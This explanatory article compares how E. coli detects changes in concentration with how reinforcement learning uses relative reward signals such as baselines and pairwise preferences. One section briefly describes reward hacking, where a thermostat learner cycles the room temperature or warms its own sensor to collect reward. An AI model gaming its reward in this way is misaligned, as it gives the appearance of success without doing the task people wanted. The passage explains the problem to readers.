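# Bacterial chemotaxis and reward signals that report only change

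## Level, change and relative change: what a feedback signal can leave out

Chemotaxis is movement in response to chemicals, such as bacteria swimming towards nutrients. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a well-studied case, swims in nearly straight runs separated by tumbles, which are random changes of direction. In a uniform liquid, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*. The cell is too small to detect a difference in concentration along its length, so it compares the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the nutrient concentration has risen, the cell runs for longer, and so it drifts towards higher concentrations.

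Much of the feedback used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, also reports a difference rather than a level. Some programs are rewarded for progress since the last step. Chatbots learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that method, traces the field back to the question of whether "basic preference signals" alone could solve hard problems. More generally, can a bacterium or a program that receives only "better" or "worse" do as well as one that receives "how good", and what can it never find out?

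### Three places, and the same three a hundred units up

The level of a quantity, such as a concentration, a temperature or the quality of an answer, is its value at one moment. A change is the difference between two levels, and a relative change is their ratio.

| Levels of the three places | Differences between neighbours | Ratios between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1.5 |
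| 101, 102, 103 | 1 and 1 | both about 1.01 |
| 100, 200, 300 | 100 and 100 | 2 and 1.5 |

An instrument that shows only differences cannot distinguish levels of 1, 2, 3 from levels of 101, 102, 103. One that shows only ratios can, but it cannot distinguish 1, 2, 3 from 100, 200, 300. Both give a change-only signal, meaning feedback that stays the same when someone adds a constant to every level or, for relative change, multiplies every level by a constant. The two kinds of signal are closely related because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Biologists call relative changes "fold changes", and *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023) explains that a circuit that detects them computes the rate of change of the logarithm of its input.

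Suppose a cell needs a level of 50 to survive. If the available levels are 1, 2 and 3, the cell dies even in the best place, while at 101, 102 and 103 it survives easily even in the worst. Feedback on differences correctly leads the cell to the best place either way, but does not distinguish between the two cases.

The problem is worse if both sets of places exist at once, say as two ponds. A learner that only compares places within one pond cannot tell which pond is better to live in. To find out, it would have to cross a channel between them and add up the changes along the way. The sum would give the level, up to a constant set by the starting point. But this requires a memory that lasts the whole journey, and *E. coli* compares concentrations over only a few seconds.

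### Reward, return, baseline, advantage

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, in general by giving each action a probability. The reward is the number that training teaches the learner to increase. In this example, it is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

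That reward depends on a level. One could instead reward the thermostat for each degree the room has moved towards 70 since the last step. The thermostat would then get no reward while the room stayed at 70, just as it would get none while the room stayed at 40.

Training usually aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

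G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and to 2 when γ is 0.5. Lambert notes that people who train language models on judgements of whole answers usually set γ to 1, since the entire answer counts as a single action.

A baseline is a value that the training procedure subtracts from the reward (or the return) before it updates the learner. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "reference point". The result is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the baseline. Three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have an average of 2, so with the average as baseline their advantages are −1, 0 and +1. Rewards of 101, 102 and 103 give the same advantages. Training then makes the answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Engineers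 thus deliberately use a baseline to turn a level into a signal that reports only change.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the chosen action. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so an equal push on every action cancels out. Lambert gives the short proof. Without a baseline, rewards of 101, 102 and 103 give whichever answer comes up a big push upwards, and the learner has to work out which answer is best from small differences between these pushes.

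But the constant is harmless only if it changes the total for every alternative by the same amount. In CartPole, another of Lambert's examples, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 for each step of balance, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. Subtracting the same number from every episode's total leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting 2 from the reward at every step, however, takes more from longer episodes, because they contain more steps. Each step of balance then earns -1, so the best policy is to drop the pole immediately.

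### What comparisons cannot reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of feedback leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited data. If two reward functions would produce identical feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same decision.

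Whether "better or worse" is enough information depends on what the learner has to decide. A learner can choose the best of a fixed set of options even if the signal leaves out a constant shared by all the options' values. It needs that constant to decide whether the best option is good enough to use, or whether to keep looking.

Feedback that gives only the order of the levels, without their sizes, leaves out even more. Suppose the choice is between getting the middle of three places for certain and flipping a coin between the best and the worst. If the levels are 1, 2 and 10, the coin flip is worth 5.5 on average and beats the certain 2. If they are 1, 9 and 10, it is still worth 5.5 but loses to the certain 9. The order of the places is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which choice is better. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that even error-free comparisons cannot guarantee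 the best policy when outcomes are uncertain, whereas most of the other kinds of feedback they examine can in a fixed environment.

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, because if the judge errs more often when two outcomes are close, the error rate measures the gap between them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the standard model of such comparisons, in which an answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. The comparisons therefore reveal the sizes of the differences between scores, but not a constant added to every score.

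Skalse and colleagues describe one setting in which the constant can also be recovered. Their idealised judge may compare any stretch of behaviour with an empty one, whose return is zero by definition. That zero is a fixed reference point that gives relative scores an absolute meaning. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the judge's errors, and people who rate chatbots normally choose between two answers rather than between an answer and nothing.

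### Compared with what?

People use "relative feedback" for at least three different things, and it's worth distinguishing them because they give different results. In the table's first row, a swimmer that reaches the place with level 2 registers +1 if it came from level 1 and −1 if it came from level 3. The same place is lower than the place with level 3 when the two are compared directly, and it scores zero when compared with the average of all three places.

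A signal that reports change over time compares a learner's present state with its recent past. If its surroundings are steady, a learner that stays put gets no signal, however good or bad the spot. The signal also doesn't distinguish the learner's progress from changes in the world. If someone pours sugar into a pond, every bacterium in it gets a signal of improvement, wherever it swims.

Comparing two alternatives requires no movement or record of the past, since the judge sees both at once. It is also practical, because people often find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give calibrated scores, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. But the preference doesn't show whether either answer is good, since a judge can pick a winner from two terrible answers as well as from two excellent ones.

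When the signal is the difference between an answer's level and an average or expected level, that reference rises as the learner improves. An answer at level 2 earns a positive signal when the average is 1.5, and a negative one once the average has risen to 2.5. This keeps up the pressure to improve, but it also means that answers of very different quality can have the same advantage early and late in training.

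### Steering by a signal, and training on it

In *E. coli*, the comparison sets the cell's immediate chance of tumbling. As far as anyone knows, the cell keeps no lasting record of which moves made the signal larger, and nothing in it changes to make the signal larger next time. Evolution shaped the network by selecting for survival and reproduction, not for a large signal. A mutant that produced a large signal while it starved would have left few descendants.

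Training on a signal differs from steering by it, because training reinforces whatever raised the signal, including behaviour the designers never had in mind. Suppose the designers of the thermostat that earns reward for each degree of progress towards 70 forgot to penalize it for degrees lost. It could then let the room cool, heat it again, and collect the same reward indefinitely. Researchers call this reward hacking; for language models, Pukdee and colleagues describe it as high scores without improvement on the tasks that matter. Only a learner whose training pushes the signal up can discover such tricks. A cell that only steers by a signal can still end up in the wrong place, but it won't get better at exploiting flaws in the signal.

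Rewards for level can be gamed too. A thermostat that controlled a lamp beside its sensor could hold the reading at 70 while the room froze. Lambert argues that in learning from human feedback, the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and this holds whether the proxy is a level or a change. So when a learner rewarded only for change goes wrong, the missing level is only one possible cause.

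### Missing from the reward, but still in view

A level that is missing from the reward can still be available elsewhere. The thermostat that is rewarded only for progress still has a thermometer, so its policy can turn the heater on at 40 degrees and off at 70, even though the reward is zero at both temperatures when the room is steady. A chatbot's training run that subtracts the average score must first compute that average, so an engineer can plot it even though the update discards it.

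Access to the level is not enough by itself, because training shapes how a policy uses the thermometer reading only through the reward. If nothing in the reward depends on whether the room is fit to live in, training does not push the thermostat to use the reading for that purpose.

In *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning* (Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee, 2026), a simulated swimmer learns to keep a cost low, and that cost is the comparison a real cell uses to steer. The swimmer's state still includes whether the concentration is above or below average.

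That work treats chemotaxis as reinforcement learning. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* (Karin and Alon, 2022) compares chemotaxis with the brain's dopamine system, which responds to rewards relative to expectation. Extending the comparison to language models trained on preferences is an inference from how the mechanisms work, and neither paper tests it.

The inference can only be as good as the match between mechanisms, so it helps to put the same four questions to the cell, the brain and each kind of machine learner:

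1. What does the signal report: a change over time, a difference between alternatives, or a distance from an average? And does it give sizes or only an order?
2. Is the level available anywhere else, for instance in what the learner observes or in what its trainers record?
3. How well does the system still find the high places?
4. What goes wrong *because* the level is missing, as opposed to what would go wrong with any imperfect signal?

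## How Escherichia coli compares the present with the last few seconds

*E. coli* is a rod about two micrometres long that swims with about six thin, helical filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor in the cell wall. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and push the cell forwards in a run. When they turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles, hardly moving forwards. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, puts the swimming speed at about 20 micrometres per second. Grognot and Taute (2021), in *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, measured about 30. The average run lasts one second, so it carries the cell ten or more times its own length.

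In steady surroundings, a run is equally likely to end in the next tenth of a second whether it has just begun or has lasted three seconds. A rising concentration of attractant lengthens runs by lowering that probability. Random collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds, so even a long run isn't straight, and information about which direction leads up the gradient quickly becomes outdated.

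### Why the cell doesn't compare its two ends

Many larger cells find their way by comparing the concentration at different points on their surface. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated how hard this would be for a bacterium. Bacteria respond strongly to a gradient in which the concentration changes by a factor of about 2.7 over 20 millimetres, yet in that gradient the concentrations at the two ends of a two-micrometre cell differ by only 1 part in 10,000. At a concentration of one micromolar, a small volume of liquid at one end of the cell holds about 60 molecules of the attractant, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 8. This variation of about 13% is more than a thousand times the difference the cell would have to detect.

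A second problem, according to Berg, is that a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules at its front than at its back, just because it is moving. If it compared the two, every direction would seem to lead to a higher concentration.

A swimming cell can sample places much farther apart than its own two ends. Macnab and Koshland supposed that it had a memory of about a minute, long enough to swim about two millimetres and meet a concentration difference of 1 part in 10. In later experiments, the memory lasted only about four seconds. Given the weighting of past concentrations measured in those experiments, a cell swimming straight at 20 micrometres per second compares places about 40 micrometres apart, where the concentrations differ by 1 part in 500. That is still 20 times the difference between its ends, and the cell also has a second or more to average out the noise.

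Alonso and Kirkegaard (*Learning optimal integration of spatial and temporal information in noisy chemotaxis*, 2024) used reinforcement learning to test whether spatial or temporal sensing works better at different cell sizes. Their simulated cell was a disc with five sensors around its edge, with realistic random variation in the number of molecules each sensor counted. They trained one version that received all five readings but had no memory, one that had a memory but received only the average reading, and one that had a memory and received all five. The reward depended on how quickly the cell reached the source or, if it failed, on how close it ended up, and not on rises in concentration as such.

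For small cells, the version with both kinds of information did no better than the one with memory alone. For large cells, it came close to the version that only compared its sensors. The shift between strategies was gradual, and at a radius of about two micrometres the combined version clearly beat both others. That radius isn't a prediction for *E. coli*, which turns at random, because the simulated cell could steer and swam at only 5 micrometres per second. Still, the simulations support the idea that a small cell loses little by ignoring the difference between its ends.

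### A jump in concentration without a gradient

To show that bacteria compare concentrations over time, Macnab and Koshland had to expose them to a concentration that changed over time but did not vary in space. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli* that behaves very similarly. A pump drove two streams of liquid, one carrying the bacteria, through a narrow tube that mixed them in about 0.2 seconds. The streams contained different concentrations of serine, an amino acid that attracts the bacteria, so mixing moved the cells suddenly from one uniform concentration to another. Macnab and Koshland began watching about half a second after the flow stopped. By then the concentration was the same on all sides of each cell, so a cell that compared its two ends would have behaved normally.

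When serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly and straight, and took up to five minutes to return to their usual mixture of runs and tumbles. When serine fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled constantly and recovered within about 12 seconds. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect. In a blind test of 15 trials, two observers each correctly identified every rise, fall and control from the swimming alone.

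Macnab and Koshland also measured swimming speed in uniform solutions containing 0, 0.01 and 1 millimolar serine. The average speeds were 28.8, 27.2 and 28.8 micrometres per second, and the swimming looked normal throughout this range. The cells thus responded temporarily to a change in concentration, then behaved much as they had before it. Macnab and Koshland reasoned that this requires two opposing internal processes, one that follows the concentration quickly and another that lags behind.

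However, their experiment doesn't show how far back the comparison reaches, because the jumps were so large that they pushed the response to its limit and held it there. Berg points out that bacteria never meet such jumps in nature, because diffusion smooths them out, and that the recovery times aren't simply related to the few seconds over which a cell compares ordinary concentrations.

### Following single cells

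In the same year, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published measurements of single *E. coli* cells, tracked in three dimensions with a microscope. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce a page of their paper. One normal cell in uniform liquid made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. A mutant that could not perform chemotaxis swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run. From 1,166 changes of direction, Berg and Brown also found that the run after a tumble tends to point somewhat forwards, so the new heading is not completely random.

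In a gradient of attractant, tracked cells made longer runs up the gradient than they did in uniform liquid. Their runs down the gradient stayed about as long as in uniform liquid. Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because it prolongs a run when conditions improve but does not shorten it when they get worse.

Tracking cells in a gradient can't by itself show whether they respond to changes over time or differences across space, since a cell swimming up the gradient meets both. In 1974 Brown and Berg separated the two with a gentler method than sudden mixing. They put cells into a uniform liquid in which an enzyme steadily produced the attractant glutamate throughout. Runs became longer in every direction. When an enzyme slowly destroyed the glutamate instead, the swimming did not change.

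### Watching one motor

Swimming cells soon leave the field of view, and responses vary widely from cell to cell. Experimenters solved both problems by gluing a cell to a glass slide by the stub of a single flagellum. The motor then turns the cell's body instead of the filament, and an observer can watch the same cell for hours. Counterclockwise rotation corresponds to running and clockwise rotation to tumbling, so the fraction of time spent turning counterclockwise measures the cell's tendency to run.

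In *Adaptation Kinetics in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Block, Segall and Berg (1983) passed liquid over such cells and slowly changed the concentration of an attractant that the cells could not digest. In one experiment, the concentration rose about tenfold over 162 seconds, at a constant percentage rate. The fraction of time the motor turned counterclockwise jumped to a higher value and stayed near it for the whole rise, whereas it would have kept climbing if the motor had followed the concentration itself. When the rise stopped, the fraction dropped below its resting value for about a minute and then recovered. Faster rises produced larger responses, so the signal reflects the size of a change as well as its direction.

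Block and colleagues also let cells settle at the lowest and highest concentrations in this range. After at least five minutes, the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by the lengths of their turns in either direction.

### How much each past second counts

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison reaches. They placed the tip of a fine pipette a few micrometres from a tethered cell and used an electric current to eject pulses of attractant, some as short as 0.02 seconds. After each pulse, the probability of counterclockwise rotation rose quickly and returned to its resting value after about one second. It then fell below that value for about three more seconds.

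This curve, with one lobe above the resting value and one below, shows how much weight the cell gives to each moment of its past. If a pulse half a second ago makes the cell more likely to run now, then the concentration half a second ago has a positive weight. A pulse two seconds ago makes it less likely to run, so that moment has a negative weight. As long as the changes are small, their effects add up, and the total effect at time t is

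response(t) = ∫ R(s) · c(t − s) ds

where c is the concentration, s is the time before the present and R(s) is the measured curve. The last second counts positively, the three seconds before it count negatively, and anything older than four seconds doesn't count at all. The positive lobe is taller and the negative one longer, but they have the same area, so the weights add up to zero. A constant added to every concentration therefore adds nothing to the response.

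The cancellation is easier to see in a simplified cell that weights all moments within each lobe equally. This cell takes the average concentration over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. Suppose the concentration rises steadily as c₀ + kt, where c₀ is the background and k is the rise per second.

- The average over the last second is the concentration half a second ago, c₀ + k(t − 0.5).
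- The average over seconds 1 to 4 ago is the concentration 2.5 seconds ago, c₀ + k(t − 2.5).
- The difference is 2k.

The background c₀ cancels out. If the concentration rises by 3 units per second, the result is 6, whether it started at 10 or at 1,000. A steady concentration gives zero, and one that falls by 3 units per second gives −6. In a real cell the lobes are rounded, so the factor isn't exactly 2, but the background cancels for lobes of any shape as long as their areas are equal.

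The cell senses concentration only through its receptors, which bind molecules of the attractant, and it compares the fraction of receptors occupied over time. That fraction rises less and less steeply as the receptors fill up. Block and colleagues worked within a tenfold range of concentrations centred on the one that fills half the receptors. Throughout that range, a given percentage change in concentration has nearly the same effect on occupancy, so the cell responds approximately to relative change. The cell is also very sensitive. Berg estimated that one more occupied receptor out of about 600 briefly raises the fraction of counterclockwise rotation by about 0.1.

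### Mutants that keep the level

The negative lobe depends on two enzymes: CheR, which adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB, which removes them. When Segall and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutants that lacked both enzymes, the cells weighted the last second much as normal cells do but had no negative lobe. In the simplified example, such a cell would be left with c₀ + k(t − 0.5), just the level half a second ago.

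In mutants lacking the two enzymes, the signal came close to tracking the level of attractant rather than changes in it. After a small, lasting rise in attractant, the mutants did not return to their resting behaviour in tests of up to 12 seconds. With longer exposures they adapted, but only partly and with a decay time of more than 30 seconds.

In mutants without another protein, CheZ, the response still had both lobes, but it was about ten times slower and reached at least 40 seconds into the past. According to Berg, a cell needs to average over about a second to avoid being misled by random variation in the number of molecules, but averaging for much longer would be a handicap. The cell would tumble several times before it had a result, and the result would describe directions in which it was no longer swimming. Longer runs wouldn't help, because collisions turn the cell off course. The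 thesis *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria* likewise reports that cells respond most strongly to changes that last about as long as a run.

### What the negative lobe is good for

Theorists have disagreed about whether a cell needs the negative lobe to climb a gradient. Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011) review the dispute in *Chemotaxis When Bacteria Remember*. The physicist de Gennes calculated that a cell with only a positive lobe still drifts towards higher concentrations, and that adding a negative lobe slows this drift. In other calculations, which considered where cells end up after a long time in a closed container, cells needed the negative lobe to gather where the concentration was highest.

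Both results can hold because drifting uphill and staying there are different tasks. A cell whose response has only a positive lobe makes longer runs wherever the concentration is high, including runs that carry it away. In simulations by Chatterjee and colleagues, cells with a purely positive, delayed response eventually collected where the concentration was lower. A cell that responded to the level could therefore be less likely to end up in regions of high concentration than one that did not respond to it.

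*The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* treats the measured curve as a trade-off between climbing quickly and eventually gathering at the peak. A response designed only for gathering makes cells move downhill at first. When the calculation gives weight to both tasks, the best curve closely resembles the one that Segall and colleagues measured.

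Chatterjee and colleagues dispute that climbing quickly conflicts with gathering strongly at the top. Some earlier models assumed that a cell's memory resets after every tumble, which experiments do not support. Without that assumption, their simulated cells could do both. They gathered best when the average run was longer than the delay of the positive peak (about half a second) and shorter than that of the negative peak (about a second and a half). Real runs average about one second, which falls within that range.

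### Good news and bad news

Berg and Brown's tracked cells did not shorten their runs when they swam toward lower attractant concentrations, but Macnab and Koshland's cells tumbled wildly after a sudden fall in concentration. Block and colleagues found an explanation that fits both results. Their tethered cells ignored very slow changes in either direction, and the threshold was much higher for falls than for rises. The experimenters had to lower the concentration two to three times as fast as they raised it to get a response of similar size. Once a fall was fast enough, the counterclockwise turns became shorter, and the response grew with the speed of the fall about as steeply as it did for rises.

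On this account, *E. coli* does respond to falling attractant concentrations, but only when they fall fast enough. The falls that the tracked cells experienced in 1972, and those caused by the slow destruction of glutamate in 1974, would have been too slow. Block and colleagues call their conclusions about falling concentrations more tentative than the rest, because the faster falls left them less time to collect data.

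Later models often simplify the threshold by having the cell ignore falls completely. In Berg's own simulation, the program ignored any negative result and let the cell tumble at its resting rate. The simulated cell made 35 runs up a gradient, and two long ones accounted for most of its progress. Chatterjee and colleagues ran their model both with and without this indifference. The cells gathered at high concentrations either way, and the best average run length stayed close to one second. The asymmetry therefore doesn't seem necessary for finding high concentrations. Berg suggests that it instead helps the cell change direction less often while it is still gathering information, because the cell lengthens good runs without cutting bad ones short.

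Some bacteria steer without changing the balance between two directions of motor rotation. Grognot and Taute tracked thousands of cells of *Caulobacter crescentus*, a freshwater species that swims forwards when its motor turns one way and backwards when it turns the other. Both kinds of run became longer when they led up the gradient, but the share of time spent on each stayed about the same. The fraction of counterclockwise rotation, the measure used for tethered *E. coli*, would therefore not have revealed the response. An earlier study had found that only the forward runs became longer, but it had tracked cells close to a glass surface. Grognot and Taute attribute the difference to the surface, which bends the cells' paths and probably weakens the response more in backward runs than in forward ones.

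## How the cell cancels the background concentration and still reaches the peak

*E. coli* responds to changes in concentration because two sets of reactions run at different speeds. The fast set carries a signal from the receptors to the motors, and the slow set then cancels the effect of any concentration that lasts.

### From receptor to motor

The receptors span the cell's membrane. Their outer ends bind attractant, and their inner ends hold the enzyme CheA. In *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008) treat each receptor as a switch that is either on or off. While a receptor is on, CheA attaches phosphate groups to a messenger protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate diffuses to the motors, binds to them and makes clockwise rotation more likely, so the cell tumbles more. The protein CheZ keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.

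Attractant favours the receptors' off state, so when more of it binds, CheA produces less phosphate-carrying CheY and the run lasts longer. CheA responds within about 0.05 seconds. Receptors switch in groups of 10 to 20 pairs, which amplifies the effect of small changes in concentration.

Methyl groups counteract the attractant, because each one favours the on state. CheR adds them and CheB removes them, at eight sites on each pair of receptors, but this process is much slower than the attractant's effect on CheA. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the concentration around immobilised cells was raised by 10%, CheA's activity dropped at once and then took about 10 seconds to recover two-thirds of the loss. That is slower than the four-second memory of tethered cells. Temperature may explain part of the difference, since *A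 modular gradient-sensing network for chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Shimizu, Tu and Berg, 2010) reports that cells could follow changes about three times as fast at 32°C as at 22°C.

### Why the activity returns to the same value

Let a be the activity, meaning the fraction of time the receptors are on, and m the average number of methyl groups on a receptor. The activity falls as the concentration c rises, and it rises with m. In its simplest form, the slow feedback is

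dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

where k sets the speed and a₀ is a fixed number. If the activity is below a₀, the receptors gain methyl groups, which push the activity back up. If it is above a₀, they lose methyl groups and it comes down. Methylation stops changing only when a = a₀. The concentration doesn't appear in the equation, so the resting activity is the same at every concentration. This is exact adaptation. Engineers call the mechanism integral feedback, because m is the running sum (the integral) of all past departures of the activity from a₀.

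The equation follows from how the two enzymes behave in Hansen and colleagues' model. CheR adds methyl groups only to receptors that are off, at a rate k_R(1 − a), and CheB removes them only from receptors that are on, at a rate k_B·a. The two rates balance when a₀ = k_R/(k_R + k_B). If k_B is twice k_R, a₀ is 1/3, about the resting activity Shimizu and colleagues measured. A cell with extra CheR has a higher resting activity and tumbles more, but its resting activity still doesn't depend on the background concentration. Adaptation would stop being exact if the attractant affected either enzyme directly rather than through receptor activity.

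In a simplified model, a receptor's activity is a = 1/(1 + c/K), where c is the concentration, K is the concentration at which the receptor is on half the time, and each methyl group multiplies K by a fixed factor. A resting activity of 1/3 requires c to be twice K. If the concentration doubles from a background to which the receptor has adapted, activity falls to 1/5 before methylation changes K, whether that background was 10 or 1,000.

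| | Background of 10 | Background of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | K = 5, activity 1/3 | K = 500, activity 1/3 |
| Just after doubling | K = 5, activity 1/5 | K = 500, activity 1/5 |
| After adaptation | K = 10, activity 1/3 | K = 1,000, activity 1/3 |

Activity drops much more steeply when receptors switch together in teams. If a team had six receptors, (c/K)⁶ would replace c/K in the formula, and doubling the concentration would cut the activity from 1/3 to less than 1/100.

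At rest, K is half the background concentration, so the receptors record that concentration. Because each methyl group multiplies K, the number of methyl groups, m, grows with the logarithm of the concentration, as Edgington and Tindall (2014) also derive in *Fold-change detection in a whole-pathway model of Escherichia coli chemotaxis*. The motors respond to CheY, which depends on the receptors' activity and not on m by itself, so at rest the recorded concentration has no effect on how the cell swims. Methylation works much like the running average that some training methods subtract from a reward.

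The mutants lacking both enzymes could sense attractant but hardly adapt to it, and cells lacking only CheR can evolve the same behavior. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes a strain without CheR that at first gave no measurable response to attractant. After evolution in the laboratory, one line responded at about the same concentrations as normal cells, but its activity stayed changed throughout the experiment, which lasted several minutes.

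Methylation can record the background concentration only over a limited range. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, adaptation was exact over four orders of magnitude of MeAsp, a form of the attractant aspartate that cells cannot digest. When simulated receptors of a single type ran out of free methylation sites, their activity fell to zero and stayed there. If attractant filled the receptors first, their activity stayed at its resting value but no longer responded to further increases in concentration.

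### What a steady rise does to the activity

Suppose the concentration grows by a constant fraction r per second, and each methyl group raises the logarithm of K by α. For K to keep pace with the concentration, m must grow at r/α per second. Putting this into the feedback equation gives

a₀ − a = r/(αk)

The activity therefore settles at a fixed amount below its resting value. This amount is proportional to the percentage rate at which the concentration rises and doesn't depend on the concentration itself.

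Shimizu and colleagues tested this using FRET. They attached one fluorescent protein to CheY and another to CheZ. When CheY and CheZ bind, energy passes between the labels and changes the colour of the light they give off, which shows how active CheA is. When MeAsp rose or fell at a steady percentage rate, the activity did settle at a constant value. Each 0.1% per second shifted the activity by about 0.03 when the change was slow. The response levelled off for fast changes, so the cell measures gentle slopes well but can hardly tell steep ones apart.

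Measurements of CheA activity showed no threshold below which a change had no effect. Block and colleagues had found such a threshold when they observed the motors. If both results are right, the threshold probably arises somewhere between CheA and the motor.

### Fold-change detection

In the table, doubling the concentration caused the same initial drop in activity at both backgrounds. Fold-change detection also requires the whole time course of the response, including the recovery time, to depend only on the ratio of new to old concentration.

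The methylation mechanism meets this requirement because doubling K from 5 to 10 takes the same number of methyl groups as doubling it from 500 to 1,000. If the feedback instead changed K by a fixed amount per second for a given activity, adaptation would still be exact, but recovery would take 100 times as long at the higher background. *Fold-change detection*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Weizmann Institute, describes a survey of half a million possible three-part circuits, of which about 10% adapted exactly but only 0.1% detected fold changes.

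Shoval and colleagues (2010), in *Fold-change detection and scalar symmetry of sensory input fields*, predicted from the structure of the feedback that bacterial chemotaxis would detect fold changes in concentration. Lazova, Ahmed and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Response rescaling in bacterial chemotaxis*. They exposed immobilised cells to a concentration of MeAsp that varied in a set pattern, then repeated the pattern with every concentration, including the background, multiplied by the same factor. The FRET signal had the same size and shape each time. Swimming cells' responses to gradients also didn't depend on the overall concentration. In further tests, the time needed to adapt stayed the same over a roughly 10,000-fold range of background concentrations.

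Accounts differ on the concentration range over which the full response stayed the same. The Weizmann notes put it at about 20 micromolar to 3 millimolar, a factor of 150. Hart, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, describe two separate ranges that together span about a factor of 1,000. Theory predicts such windows. A receptor binds more strongly when off than when on, and it responds to ratios only at concentrations well between the dissociation constants of the two states. The response follows absolute differences below that window, and the receptor is full above it.

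Clausznitzer, Micali and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Chemical Environments of Bacteria from Receptor Signaling*, link the two ranges to the two most common receptor types, Tar and Tsr, which bind MeAsp at different concentrations. The match is imperfect because the second measured range falls where their model shifts from one receptor type to the other. They also found that fold-change detection is only approximate for large jumps in concentration, after which recovery times differed between backgrounds.

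For a cell looking for food, the main benefit is that it moves the same way near a rich source as near a poor one with the same shape. A source that releases attractant twice as fast doubles the concentration everywhere around it but leaves all the ratios unchanged. In a 1973 experiment described in the Weizmann notes, bacteria swam in a dish with a uniform background of MeAsp, next to a pipette containing 3.2 times the background concentration. About the same number entered the pipette in an hour across a thousandfold range of backgrounds.

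### How following ratios leads to high levels

A response to relative change still makes cells gather where the level is highest. To see why, treat a population as having two motions. Cells drift up the gradient at a speed χ·d(ln c)/dx, which is proportional to the relative steepness of the concentration. They also spread out at random, at a rate given by a diffusion coefficient D. After a long time in a closed space, the two flows cancel at every point. If p is the density of cells,

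χ · p · d(ln c)/dx = D · dp/dx

Dividing both sides by D·p gives d(ln p)/dx = β·d(ln c)/dx, where β = χ/D. The logarithm of the density is therefore β times the logarithm of the concentration, plus a constant. In other words,

p is proportional to c^β

If a pond has two equally wide peaks, with concentrations of 1 and 2, and β is 10, the higher peak ends up with 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many cells as the lower one. Multiplying every concentration in the pond by 100 doesn't change this, because the peaks are then at 100 and 200 and their ratio is still 2. Adding 100 to every concentration instead puts the peaks at 101 and 102, and the higher one ends up with only about 1.1 times as many cells.

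The population sorts itself between two peaks according to their levels, even though no cell remembers the whole journey from one to the other. Each cell's position preserves the effect of its past movement, because a cell that has moved up a rise makes its next slightly biased movement from there. These biases build up along the path just as the relative changes do, so the final densities reflect the total change between the peaks. This works only if cells can travel between the peaks, so two unconnected ponds would keep the numbers of cells they started with.

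Mattingly and colleagues' 2021 measurements put χ at about 4,300 square micrometres per second. The speed of their cells and how long they kept their direction give a D of about 180 in the same units. Dividing χ by D gives a rough β of 24, at which a twofold difference in level would lead to a ratio of 17 million to 1. Real populations would crowd the peak or eat the attractant long before reaching that ratio, but the estimate suggests that a β of 10 doesn't exaggerate how strongly cells gather.

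The calculation assumes that cells spread equally fast everywhere, which would be false if run lengths depended on the concentration. Clark and Grant, in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, illustrate the problem with gas in a closed tube that holds dense steel wool at one end and sparse wool at the other. Molecules heading for the sparse end travel farther on average between collisions, but the gas still ends up evenly spread through the free space because molecules leaving the sparse end also travel farther. Exact adaptation avoids this problem in bacteria by giving resting cells the same average run length at every concentration.

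### Slow escape, and climbing against gathering

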